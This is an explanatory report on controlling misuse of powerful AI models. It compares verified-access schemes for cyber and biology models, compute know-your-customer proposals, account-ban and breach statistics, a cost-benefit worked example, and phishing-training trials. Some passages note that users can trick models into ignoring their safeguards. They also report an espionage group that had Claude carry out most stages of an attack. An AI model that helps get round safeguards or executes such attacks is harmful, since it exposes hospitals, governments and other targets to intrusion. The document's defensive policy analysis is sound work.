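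The argument for resilience also depends on somebody building the defences in time. Uren interprets a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, as an admission that attackers can no longer be kept from powerful AI. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and that governments have done little about it. They partly blame the American system, in which resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the executive can impose restrictions alone. They would rather improve ordinary policymaking than rely on emergency powers, but they accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. The Stimson Center likewise concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

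## The case for verified access, and how such programmes work

Even people who oppose restriction can accept delaying the release of a dangerous capability by some months, so somebody has to decide who may use it in the meantime. A provider can keep it from everyone outside the company. Supporters of verified access would rather admit vetted users immediately, and more as defences improve.

### Making use of the adaptation buffer

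In her 2025 essay, Toner treats the adaptation buffer as time to prepare for a capability that will spread anyway. Verified access lets defenders use the capability itself to prepare. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital appointment systems, and downloadable models will match it in six months. If the developer gives the companies that make these systems access on the first day, they have six months to find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find. Without access, the companies would know about the threat but have to look for the flaws with older tools.

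Vetting uses up some of that time. If a developer takes two months to check its first applicants, they have four left. But careless checks may give an attacker the model at the start, leaving the attacker's targets with no buffer.

Verified access also reduces the loss from wrongly rejecting honest users, as Anderljung and Hazell's calculation shows. In the example of a million users and ten attackers, vetting wrongly turned away 20,000 honest people, who lost access to the whole model, worth $100 to each of them. If they instead kept the ordinary model and lost only the most dangerous abilities, worth $10 to each of them, the total value lost would fall from $2 million to $200,000. If the attackers needed those abilities, the scheme would still prevent $8 million of expected harm, and the ratio of harm prevented to value lost would rise from 4 to 40. With the smaller attacks, for which vetting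 did more harm than good, the ratio would rise from 0.4 to 4.

This leaves out the time people spend applying. If all one million users spent $10 worth of time proving who they are, the total cost would be $10 million, more than the harm prevented. Verified access therefore works best when most people never need to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the guide to its scheme for security professionals, exempts routine work such as reviewing code and patching known flaws.

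OpenAI bases its own scheme on "democratized access", which *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes as making the tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse. The company wants to use clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and to automate them over time, because it does not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

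Automatic checks could help a technician at a small clinic, whom a company might overlook if it chose its partners by hand. But attackers can prepare for criteria they can read in advance, and OpenAI does not rely on such checks alone. It still chooses who can use its most permissive model, which it first offered to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

### Where to put the identity check

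Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checking the customers of companies that rent out computing power. Under their scheme, the US government would set a threshold of computing power, high enough to spare ordinary customers, and revise it as the technology changes. Providers would have to identify who is behind any use above it. The government would build enough expertise to run the scheme with the industry and would encourage other countries to adopt it.

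The argument for the scheme resembles the one for hosted models. A country that exports a chip loses control of it, while a company that rents out the same chip can limit a customer's use and cut it off at any time. The scheme would also give officials early warning of surprising advances. It would do less to stop misuse of existing models, because running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training a leading one, and a criminal doing so would probably stay below the threshold.

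A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies a related idea to China. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Operators need to know who their customers are to comply. But the rule is based on where customers come from, so a data centre could comply fully while renting computers to an American fraudster.

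Other proposals place the check on access to the model itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024) that developers offer a separate service for biology. Few customers of the ordinary service ask about anything close to dangerous laboratory work, so it could then refuse all such requests, including many innocent ones. Biologists who need answers would prove their identity and use the separate service. The ordinary model would not have to judge borderline requests, which models do badly. The identity check would matter more, however, because anyone who passed it would reach a model that refuses much less.

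*Know Your Scientist* (2026) deals with specialised tools, such as those that design proteins. It argues that filters suit these tools poorly, because nobody can reliably predict from a new protein's design what the protein will do. It proposes three tiers of checks, all of which apply to the same user:

- A research institution vouches for its scientists and takes responsibility for vetting them.
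- Software compares what the tool produces with known dangerous sequences.
- The provider watches for behaviour that does not fit the scientist's declared purpose.

Suppose a botanist registers to study plant enzymes and then spends a week redesigning a toxin. The change of subject should attract attention, even though her university's endorsement would not have prevented the work and the sequence comparison might miss a design that resembles nothing on file. The proposal needs no new laws, and its method is based on banks' checks for money laundering. It works less well for scientists without an institution to vouch for them.

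The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a managed access framework for biological AI tools in January 2026. Managed access lies between publishing a tool and keeping it secret, and the appropriate controls depend on how much harm the tool could do. Under this approach, a developer would check users of a tool for redesigning viruses more strictly than users of a harmless image-sorting program.

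### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could get access by passing an automated identity check, while teams that wanted even more permissive models could request an invitation. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can examine compiled software for flaws without its source code.

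OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows the response at each level to a request for code that exploits a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. A defender might use such code to confirm that a repair works. The default GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a program that looks for affected versions. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model writes the attack code and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

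The user then asks to run the attack against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines again and suggests checks on systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three, builds a tool for attacking live targets and tries it successfully on a test machine. Nothing in the request shows that the user has permission to attack that address, so OpenAI has to rely on what it knows about the user, account controls and monitoring.

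OpenAI says that this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Its training mainly made it more willing to help with cybersecurity tasks. Someone who tricks the ordinary model into ignoring its safeguards therefore gets much the same capability without verifying their identity, so the identity check can protect the public only as well as those safeguards do. In April, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for broad release of its models at the time. It expected versions of them to suffice for its next, more powerful models, but expected later models to need more extensive defences.

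Even for verified users, OpenAI blocks requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. It may also restrict customers whose data it does not keep, particularly if they reach the model through another company's platform, because it then knows less about who is asking and why. It expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying users, limiting them to approved purposes and detecting misuse.

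### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI applies the same approach to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research that can analyse proteins, plan experiments and help with laboratory problems. Eligible organisations with business agreements can request access, and only their approved users may use the model. Buying a subscription is not enough, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Request access* includes legitimate scientific research by the organisation among its principles for judging applicants.

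An independent security tester can join Trusted Access for Cyber with a passport, but OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind through institutions, an approach close to the first tier of *Know Your Scientist*. Offering access through institutions is easier to defend in biology than in software, because serious laboratory work usually happens inside an institution, while amateurs find many software flaws at home.

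After the model's research preview, OpenAI widened access to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*). It also funds access for some developers of defences against disease (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). One of them, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens DNA orders for dangerous designs. If the software works, verified access will have helped build a defence that also works against attackers who use other models.

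So far the evidence from biology consists mostly of plans. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how AI could help its scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind to screen enzymes faster. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* puts trusted access first among the five pillars of its strategy, followed by faster development of medical countermeasures. Countermeasures will take much longer to deliver than a software fix, so verified access has to begin earlier in biology to be equally useful.

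### Project Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a restricted release in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing, although some people used the model without authorisation. In June, Anthropic released the next generation as two models. Claude Fable 5 gave the public a Mythos-class model with safeguards that block dual-use security work, while Claude Mythos 5 went to selected defenders. Apart from a brief suspension that the US government imposed that month, a novelist or an accountant could use the more capable model without verification. Releasing two models therefore removed much of the burden that restriction had placed on people with no interest in security.

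Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that the leading laboratories were converging on selective access, which lets them sell their most capable security models while controlling who uses them. This commercial motive does not make the safety argument wrong, but it does make a company's enthusiasm for its own access programme weak evidence that the programme works.

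Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) describes a way to offer Mythos's capabilities without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's large business customers can have the model scan code they own, and they receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They cannot ask it to write an attack. Other security companies are building Mythos into their own products on the same principle. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model towards harmful work.

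A hospital without security specialists may find this arrangement more useful than access to the model itself, because it gets a proposed repair without having to know how to question the model. The provider still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code, since a list of flaws would also interest an attacker.

### Google's two-week head start

*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners. Google gave priority to governments, operators of essential services such as hospitals and energy networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. They received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing flaws. Flynn calls early access an "adaptation window", a term close to Toner's.

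At the end of September, Google introduced a stronger general model, Gemini 4 Argon, but did not release it to the public. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Google gave it to vetted security experts, offered the US government early access and planned to collect testers' comments before a wider release. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the version for defenders came without the usual guardrails.

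Google made Argon available to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), about two weeks after vetted experts got access. Two weeks is enough time to scan a large program and repair its worst flaws, but hardly enough for thousands of hospitals to install the repairs. The short delay is easier to defend if the public version refuses to help with attacks, as Google designed it to do. The experts' lasting advantage would then come from using a version with fewer safeguards, and the length of the head start would matter less.

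### Applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's scheme for security professionals shows what verification involves in practice. In July 2026, it had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked requests into prohibited ones, such as writing ransomware, and dual-use ones, such as exploiting a flaw. Approval unlocked only the dual-use ones. One applicant published the resulting email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which reports that Anthropic will no longer block activities such as basic penetration testing by default. (Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.)

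In October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added Mythos 5.1 to all of them. By December the tiers differed as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
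| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Suppose a company with ten employees tests the security of hospital networks. This is offensive security work, so the company needs Red Team Access. It has to apply from a Claude Enterprise or developer account, because Anthropic's smaller Team plan allows only Defense Access. One administrator applies for the whole company. She gives its legal name, address and registration number, shows her own government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

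Next she has to show that the company does what she says. A well-known firm could provide a single credential, such as full membership of FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Hers has none, so she must meet all of Anthropic's conditions for smaller firms:

- The company registered at least a year ago.
- It publishes information about its testing services.
- At least two of its testers hold recognised certificates in offensive security.
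- It can supply a client reference, a test report or a description of contracted work from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

She also attests to the company's own security. Staff must log in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a physical key, using company accounts on devices the company controls. The company must run background checks and limit the outside connections its computers can make. An attestation is the company's word, so a careless firm could promise more than it does. Anthropic can enforce some conditions itself, for example by keeping the special access off on developer accounts until the relevant settings meet the tier's requirements.

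The company must usually let Anthropic retain its data so that Anthropic can look for misuse. An October version of the guide, also called Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), adds that by default people must be able to review requests flagged by automated monitors. This is awkward for the company because its requests could reveal the weaknesses of a hospital that expects confidentiality. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in storage they control.

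Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but in December it was taking longer because of high demand. A company that qualifies for Defense Access can use that during the review. Approval for the lower tier can be quick. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that, under the earlier version of the programme, Claude blocked its writer's work one morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon.

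Approval still does not cover the company's main business, which is working for hospitals. By default, it allows only independent research and work on the company's own systems. To serve hospitals, the company needs a second approval for a "managed service", and getting it takes about a week. The company's staff must operate the model and review the results, while the hospital receives a finished report and never queries the model or sees its raw answers. A named company officer has to take responsibility. If the company serves clients without this approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

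Specialized Access is harder to get. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without a new review for current models.

Anthropic may refuse an organisation if it cannot verify what the organisation does, or if somebody might divert the model to another purpose or force the organisation to share it. It is more cautious about companies that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. A rejected applicant keeps access to the ordinary models and can apply again after seven days, which matters because Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an approval at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

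Six months after Project Glasswing began, the October change allowed independent researchers with a paid plan and proof of identity to apply to use Mythos 5.1 for defensive work. But it also tightened access for penetration testing, which the September email had listed among basic dual-use activities, by requiring an organisation and stronger evidence.

Six months is also close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far downloadable models lag. If that estimate was right, many independent defenders became eligible for a Mythos model at about the time attackers could expect something similar to Mythos Preview. Earlier entrants had a real advantage, but for everyone who came later, verified access was a way to keep up with attackers, with little or no head start.

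### How the conditions shape use

The identity check determines whether the hospital testers may use the model, and many of the other conditions affect how they work once they have access. Anthropic tells approved organisations to give each employee only the access that the job requires. A company that exceeds its limit of Red Team users loses the special access in every workspace until it complies, which gives administrators a good reason not to add colleagues as a favour.

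Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets similar conditions. Partners may give the model only to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell their access. Google looks into their security history and ethical record before admitting them. Since 1 June 2026, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection.

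These rules mainly guard against careless users. An honest tester who falls for a fake login page could give a criminal an account with few safeguards, and a physical security key makes that much less likely. Replacing API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model) every seven days limits the damage if somebody leaves one in a public file. Anthropic plans to stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

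Some access conditions turn professional norms into requirements. For example, a company's own testing team can get Red Team Access only if it confirms that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Good testers already do this, and the condition gives others a reason to start, because they could lose a tool their work depends on. An employer whose staff all pass a short course on responsible AI has much less leverage over them.

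Monitoring may also make users more careful, since they know that Anthropic keeps their requests and that a person may read the suspicious ones. It could equally drive away people with legitimate secrets. The companies' announcements do little to show which is happening, because OpenAI and Google report how many users or partners they have, but not how many applicants they rejected or how many approved users they later caught breaking the rules. Without those figures, outsiders cannot distinguish a programme that deters attackers from one that no attacker has tried to enter.

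### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The main promise of these programmes is that defenders will repair software before attackers exploit it, so the number of flaws a model finds can be a misleading measure of success. Kovacs reports, for example, Google's announcement that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Until a hospital installs a repair, the discovery does not protect it and also puts it at risk, because anyone who learns of the flaw could target it.

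Flynn says that Google's tools can produce verified repairs in minutes, where people took weeks. That would remove one bottleneck, but the comparison covers only the time to produce a repair, not the time to install it. Anthropic requires a person to review and approve every repair its scanning service suggests. This is a sensible precaution against repairs that break something else, but it means the pace is still limited by how quickly people can review them.

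According to Anthropic's August account of Project Glasswing, partners received time to find and fix flaws, and the project helped to scan and patch widely used programs. The account doesn't say how many flaws the partners found or how many they fixed. Finding many but fixing few would suggest that Glasswing had mostly produced a backlog, while fixing nearly all of them would be good evidence that this buffer had worked.

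OpenAI said in April that Codex Security, its tool for checking code, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws since its recent launch. The number of flaws fixed is a better measure than the number found, though "contributed" leaves open how much the tool did, and OpenAI did not say how many serious flaws it had found in total. The figure supports the claim that AI helps defenders, but it cannot show that vetting users made the difference, because Codex Security is a separate product from Trusted Access for Cyber.

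Volunteers maintain many of the programs that most need repair. Glasswing gave $4 million directly to organisations that secure open-source software. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund of Claude credits for finding and repairing flaws in such projects. The credits can pay for a great deal of scanning and many proposed repairs, but not for the time volunteers spend checking the results.

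## Who causes the harm, and which measure can reach them

People who want to restrict AI tools mostly worry about malicious users, while people who want to train users mostly worry about careless ones. They therefore disagree partly about how much harm each kind of user causes. Courses on responsible AI would hardly matter if a few criminals caused almost all the harm, and identity checks would hardly matter if hurried office workers did, because most of those workers would pass them honestly.

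AI companies publish figures on the accounts they ban, and security companies publish figures on data breaches. Both kinds of figures are useful, but they measure different things, and most of the figures don't measure harm.

### Banned accounts and misuse reports

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the same months a year earlier. This sixteenfold rise does not measure growth in malicious users, because the total includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not say how many of them were doing anything dangerous. One customer can also hold many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one reseller network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Such networks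 replace the accounts they lose, so each ban adds to the count without removing a user.

Some of the banned users had done nothing wrong. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about one for every nine appeals. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700, about one for every thirty (Anthropic, 2026).

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the total number of such bans was higher. The paper scored each user from 0 to 100 on the threat they posed, how far the model could help them, and the actual or potential damage. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the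 increase.

Few of these users seem to have been very dangerous. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, includes Anthropic's data on 793 attackers from almost the same period, and Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risk. But one dangerous user can matter more than all the rest. The highest-scoring user in Guru and colleagues' data was a suspected state-sponsored espionage group that broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many techniques, but this group stood out because it had Claude carry out most stages of the attack by itself.

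In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) still described attackers as adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. By September 2026, AI was executing or coordinating the attack in most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what malicious users can do but not how often they do it.

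Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One of them had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched the code for passwords and keys that developers had carelessly left there. This carelessness made his break-ins easier, though it did not necessarily come from the developers' use of AI. The group also used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would not have helped, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer.

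Except for one case in which somebody copied a model's abilities, all the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so vetting Mythos users would not have stopped these attackers. Checking every account might have stopped some of them, but it would have been a much greater burden on everyone else.

### Breaches and careless leaks

Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, mostly from late 2024 to late 2025. Outsiders were responsible for 88% of them and insiders for 12%, and many of the insiders had made mistakes or taken a shortcut. Miscellaneous errors accounted for 8% of breaches and deliberate misuse of access for 3%.

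These figures cover all breaches, and most of the outsiders may not have needed AI, so the figures support measures against malicious people less strongly than they seem to. Staff also contributed unintentionally to 62% of breaches, for example by falling for a fake email. In those cases an employee's mistake helped a malicious attacker, so a company could have prevented some of the losses by stopping the attacker or preventing the mistake.

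Verizon has separate data from software that detects sensitive information leaving company systems. The software recorded 858,440 events in which staff broke company rules by sending data to outside AI tools. The data was most often source code, and 3.2% of the events involved research or technical documents. These events are now the third most common type of non-malicious insider action that the software detects, and their share has quadrupled in a year. One reason is probably that far more people use AI. According to Verizon, 45% of employees now use it regularly on work devices, up from 15%, and 67% of users do so through accounts their employer does not control.

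The harm this causes is hard to estimate. An engineer who pastes code into a personal chatbot account has broken a rule, but the company may lose nothing if nobody else reads the code. Verizon counts a breach only when it can confirm that data reached an unauthorised party, so many of these events would not appear in its breach figures.

IBM (2026) sponsored a study of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, and these cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the study found that shadow AI was involved in 43% of incidents, up from 20% a year earlier, at an average cost of $5.39 million. Nearly half of the shadow AI incidents led to lost or compromised data.

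Careless and malicious use therefore look about equally expensive per incident, but only among organisations that had already suffered a breach. The study leaves out the many companies where someone pasted a client's records into a chatbot and nothing happened. If each of Verizon's 858,440 events had cost $5.39 million, they would have cost $4.6 trillion altogether, an implausible total. The averages also cover the whole cost of a breach, not just the part that AI added. An incident that involves shadow AI may also involve a criminal, so the same loss could count towards both figures.

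IBM's figures may not be a fair test of either strategy. According to Baker Donelson, deepfake impersonation accounted for 45% of the AI-driven attacks, and limits on who can use a coding model would do little to prevent it. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the organisations had no governance processes to limit shadow AI. Because these employers hardly tried to shape use, their losses are weak evidence of what a serious effort would achieve.

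### Harm that nobody counts

A provider can ban only the malicious users it detects on its own service. It cannot see what people do with downloaded models, and it may see only part of an operation that uses several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use different models at different stages of their work. A provider may also need help detecting misuse on its own service. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation that used ChatGPT after a lead from WhatsApp (OpenAI, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026).

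Breach studies miss other losses. Verizon's study does not cover fraud against individuals, so it cannot show whether AI has made romance or investment scams more successful. Victims often keep the details of a breach secret, and some do not know them. In IBM's 2025 study, 8% of organisations were unsure whether attackers had compromised them through AI systems (VentureBeat, 2025).

Careless use also causes harm without any leak. If a department makes a bad decision because of a fact that a chatbot invented, the harm does not appear in breach reports. These sources also cannot measure a catastrophe that has not happened yet. The available figures have large gaps for both groups, so they cannot show which group does more damage overall.

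### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of each group's harm matters. Unlike the earlier example of a million users and ten attackers, it includes careless users and displacement.

Suppose a tool has 1,000,000 users. Of these, 200,000 are careless, and each has a 5% chance per year of causing a $10,000 loss. Another 100 are malicious, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected harm per year is the sum of two terms:

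Careless harm = 200,000 × 5% × $10,000 = $100 million

Malicious harm = 100 × 1% × $1 billion = $1 billion

Training costs $10 per user, or $10 million for everyone, so it pays for itself only if it prevents more than 10% of careless incidents. If it prevents 20%, the employer gains $10 million after costs, and if it prevents 5%, the employer loses $5 million. Training only the 200,000 careless users, if the employer could identify them, would cost $2 million and break even by preventing 2% of incidents. The employer may be able to identify some of them, since Verizon's data contributors find that a small group of employees commits many of the policy violations.

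Suppose the provider introduces a gate, such as a mandatory identity check. It stops 60 of the 100 malicious users, but 30 of those find an equally good substitute. The gate therefore prevents 30% of the malicious harm, or $300 million. It also shuts out 50,000 legitimate users, who lose $2,000 each, or $100 million in all. Leaving aside the cost of running the checks, the net gain is $200 million.

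That result depends heavily on the estimate of malicious harm, the least certain number in the example. Legitimate users lose the same amount because of the gate, however much damage the attackers would have done.

| Expected malicious harm | Harm the gate prevents | Loss to legitimate users | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $300 million | $100 million | Gain of $200 million |
| About $333 million | $100 million | $100 million | Break-even |
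| $100 million | $30 million | $100 million | Loss of $70 million |

Lowering each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.1% is enough to move from the top row to the bottom one. Two people who disagree only about that probability could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the gate.

### Different measures act on different terms

Training reduces only careless harm, so even a perfect course would leave the $1 billion of malicious harm. The gate reduces almost only malicious harm, because careless people have genuine passports and honest purposes and so pass its checks. If a fifth of the 50,000 users it excludes were careless, it would also incidentally prevent about $5 million of careless harm, provided they did not make the same mistakes with another tool.

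Knowing which group does more harm is therefore not enough to choose a measure. In the original example, malicious harm is ten times as large as careless harm, yet training is still worth paying for if it prevents more than a tenth of careless incidents. If malicious harm falls to $100 million, the gate becomes a bad idea, but the case for training does not change. A provider or government could reasonably use both measures, either one or neither.

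To apply the calculation to a real tool, someone would have to know:

- how many careless incidents happen each year and what they cost
- what share of them training prevents
- how many malicious users there are, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do
- what share of malicious users a gate stops, and how many of those find a substitute
- how many legitimate users it excludes and what they lose.

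Displacement matters less when the possible damage is very large. With $1 billion of malicious harm, the gate is worthwhile until about 83% of the attackers it stops find an equal substitute, but with $100 million it produces a net loss even if none of them find one. The loss to legitimate users can matter just as much. If verified access cut that loss from $2,000 to $200 per person, the gate would produce a net gain of $20 million even at the lowest level of malicious harm in the table.

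Some of these quantities are much easier to measure than others. The example has 10,000 careless incidents a year, so a course that prevented a tenth of them would leave 9,000, and a provider that recorded incidents well would notice the difference. An employer with 1,000 staff would expect only ten incidents a year and could not tell whether a fall to nine was due to the course or to luck. Counting incidents can therefore provide convincing evidence about training, but only in large groups.

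A few years without a catastrophic attack are only weak evidence that access restrictions are unnecessary, because rare attacks are hard to measure by counting. Malicious harm averaging $100 million a year could mean one $1 billion attack every ten years, which would leave about a 60% chance of seeing no attack in five years. Even if attacks came about once every three years, often enough for the restrictions to break even, the chance of five years without one would be nearly 20%.

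Estimates of malicious harm have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of what models can help people do and records of failed attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such estimates are personal judgements. Their objection is strong here but much weaker for careless harm, because employers could learn a great deal by recording what their staff's mistakes cost.

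## Does training change what people do?

A course on responsible AI is worthwhile only if people make fewer mistakes afterwards. In the earlier example of a million users, it had to prevent more than a tenth of careless incidents. The best evidence on whether workplace training can do this comes from training against phishing emails, which trick people into opening malicious links or giving away passwords. Employers have run this training for years, and they can test it by sending staff fake phishing emails and counting how many people click.

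Organizations mostly use two kinds of training. Annual awareness courses are compulsory online lessons, usually videos and quizzes, that cover phishing and other threats. The computer scientist Grant Ho says in the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* that insurers or regulators often require them. Embedded training begins with a fake phishing email, or lure. Anyone who clicks on it sees a page that reveals the test and explains how to spot the next one. The idea is that people learn best right after a mistake.

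### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied both kinds at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. In 2023, 19,789 employees, randomly assigned to five groups of about 3,950, received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page whenever they clicked. Depending on the group, the page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email that had just fooled them. The fifth, a control group, saw an error message that did not mention phishing.

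People in the four trained groups were 9.5% less likely to click than people in the control group. The average difference was 1.7 percentage points, so training would prevent about 17 clicks each time a similar email reached 1,000 employees. In a trial this large, a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of lure mattered far more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An attacker can therefore easily cancel out the benefit of training by writing a better email.

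A small reduction also helps little when a single click is enough to let an attacker in. Suppose an attacker writes to ten employees, each of whom has a 14% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 78%. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, the chance that at least one clicks is still 73%.

The annual course was compulsory, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group to study. They compared staff by how long ago they had finished the course and found no significant difference. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for more than a year. This does not rule out a benefit that lasts for years, but earlier studies found that what people learn in security courses fades within months. A useful course should therefore have made at least the recent trainees more careful.

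The trial took place at one employer and measured clicks rather than stolen passwords. The error message may have made some people in the control group suspicious, in which case the true benefit of embedded training is slightly larger than 1.7 points. That benefit would have to be many times larger to match the difference between an easy lure and a hard one.

### Who finishes the training

Embedded training teaches only the people who click, who in a typical month were about 10% of the hospital's staff. Many of the others needed the lesson too, since 56% of employees clicked at least once during the eight months, including hundreds who avoided the first seven lures and clicked on the eighth.

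People who did reach a training page completed the training in only 24% of visits, and more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. The completion rate was about the same on first visits (23%) as on later ones (24%), so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to explain the low rate.

The most encouraging result is that people who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on later lures than people who were offered the same kind of exercise but did not finish it. However, the hospital did not choose at random who finished. If careful employees click on 8% of lures and hurried ones on 10% regardless of training, and only the careful ones finish the exercise, the finishers will click 20% less often than the others even though they have learned nothing.

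Ho and colleagues recognise this problem but offer a reason to think that the exercise taught people something. If finishers did better only because they were more careful to begin with, those who finished the plain text page should have done better too, and they did not. This is reasonable evidence, but the interactive exercise took more effort to finish because people had to answer every question. Only 15.6% completed its general version, compared with 32.6% for the general text page, so the interactive finishers may have been an unusually conscientious group.

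Even if the whole 19% is real, an employer can't get it just by making everyone finish. Someone who clicks through the questions to get back to work may learn less than someone who chose to answer them.

### Two more trials

Embedded training did worse in an earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021). More than 14,000 employees of a large company received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. If they fell for one, half of them saw a training page they could choose to read. That half did something dangerous, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the other half.

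The training page gave sensible advice, but it may have made people less careful by making them feel safe. In a questionnaire that Lain and colleagues sent out afterwards, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the company had just blocked a real attack. The questionnaire cannot confirm that this feeling caused the extra mistakes, but an employer could easily make its page clearer.

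*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory training at an American financial technology company. One group of about 6,000 employees watched videos and took a quiz. A second group of about the same size also did interactive exercises. A control group of 462 received no training until after the trial. Each of the 12,511 participants was then sent one simulated phishing message.

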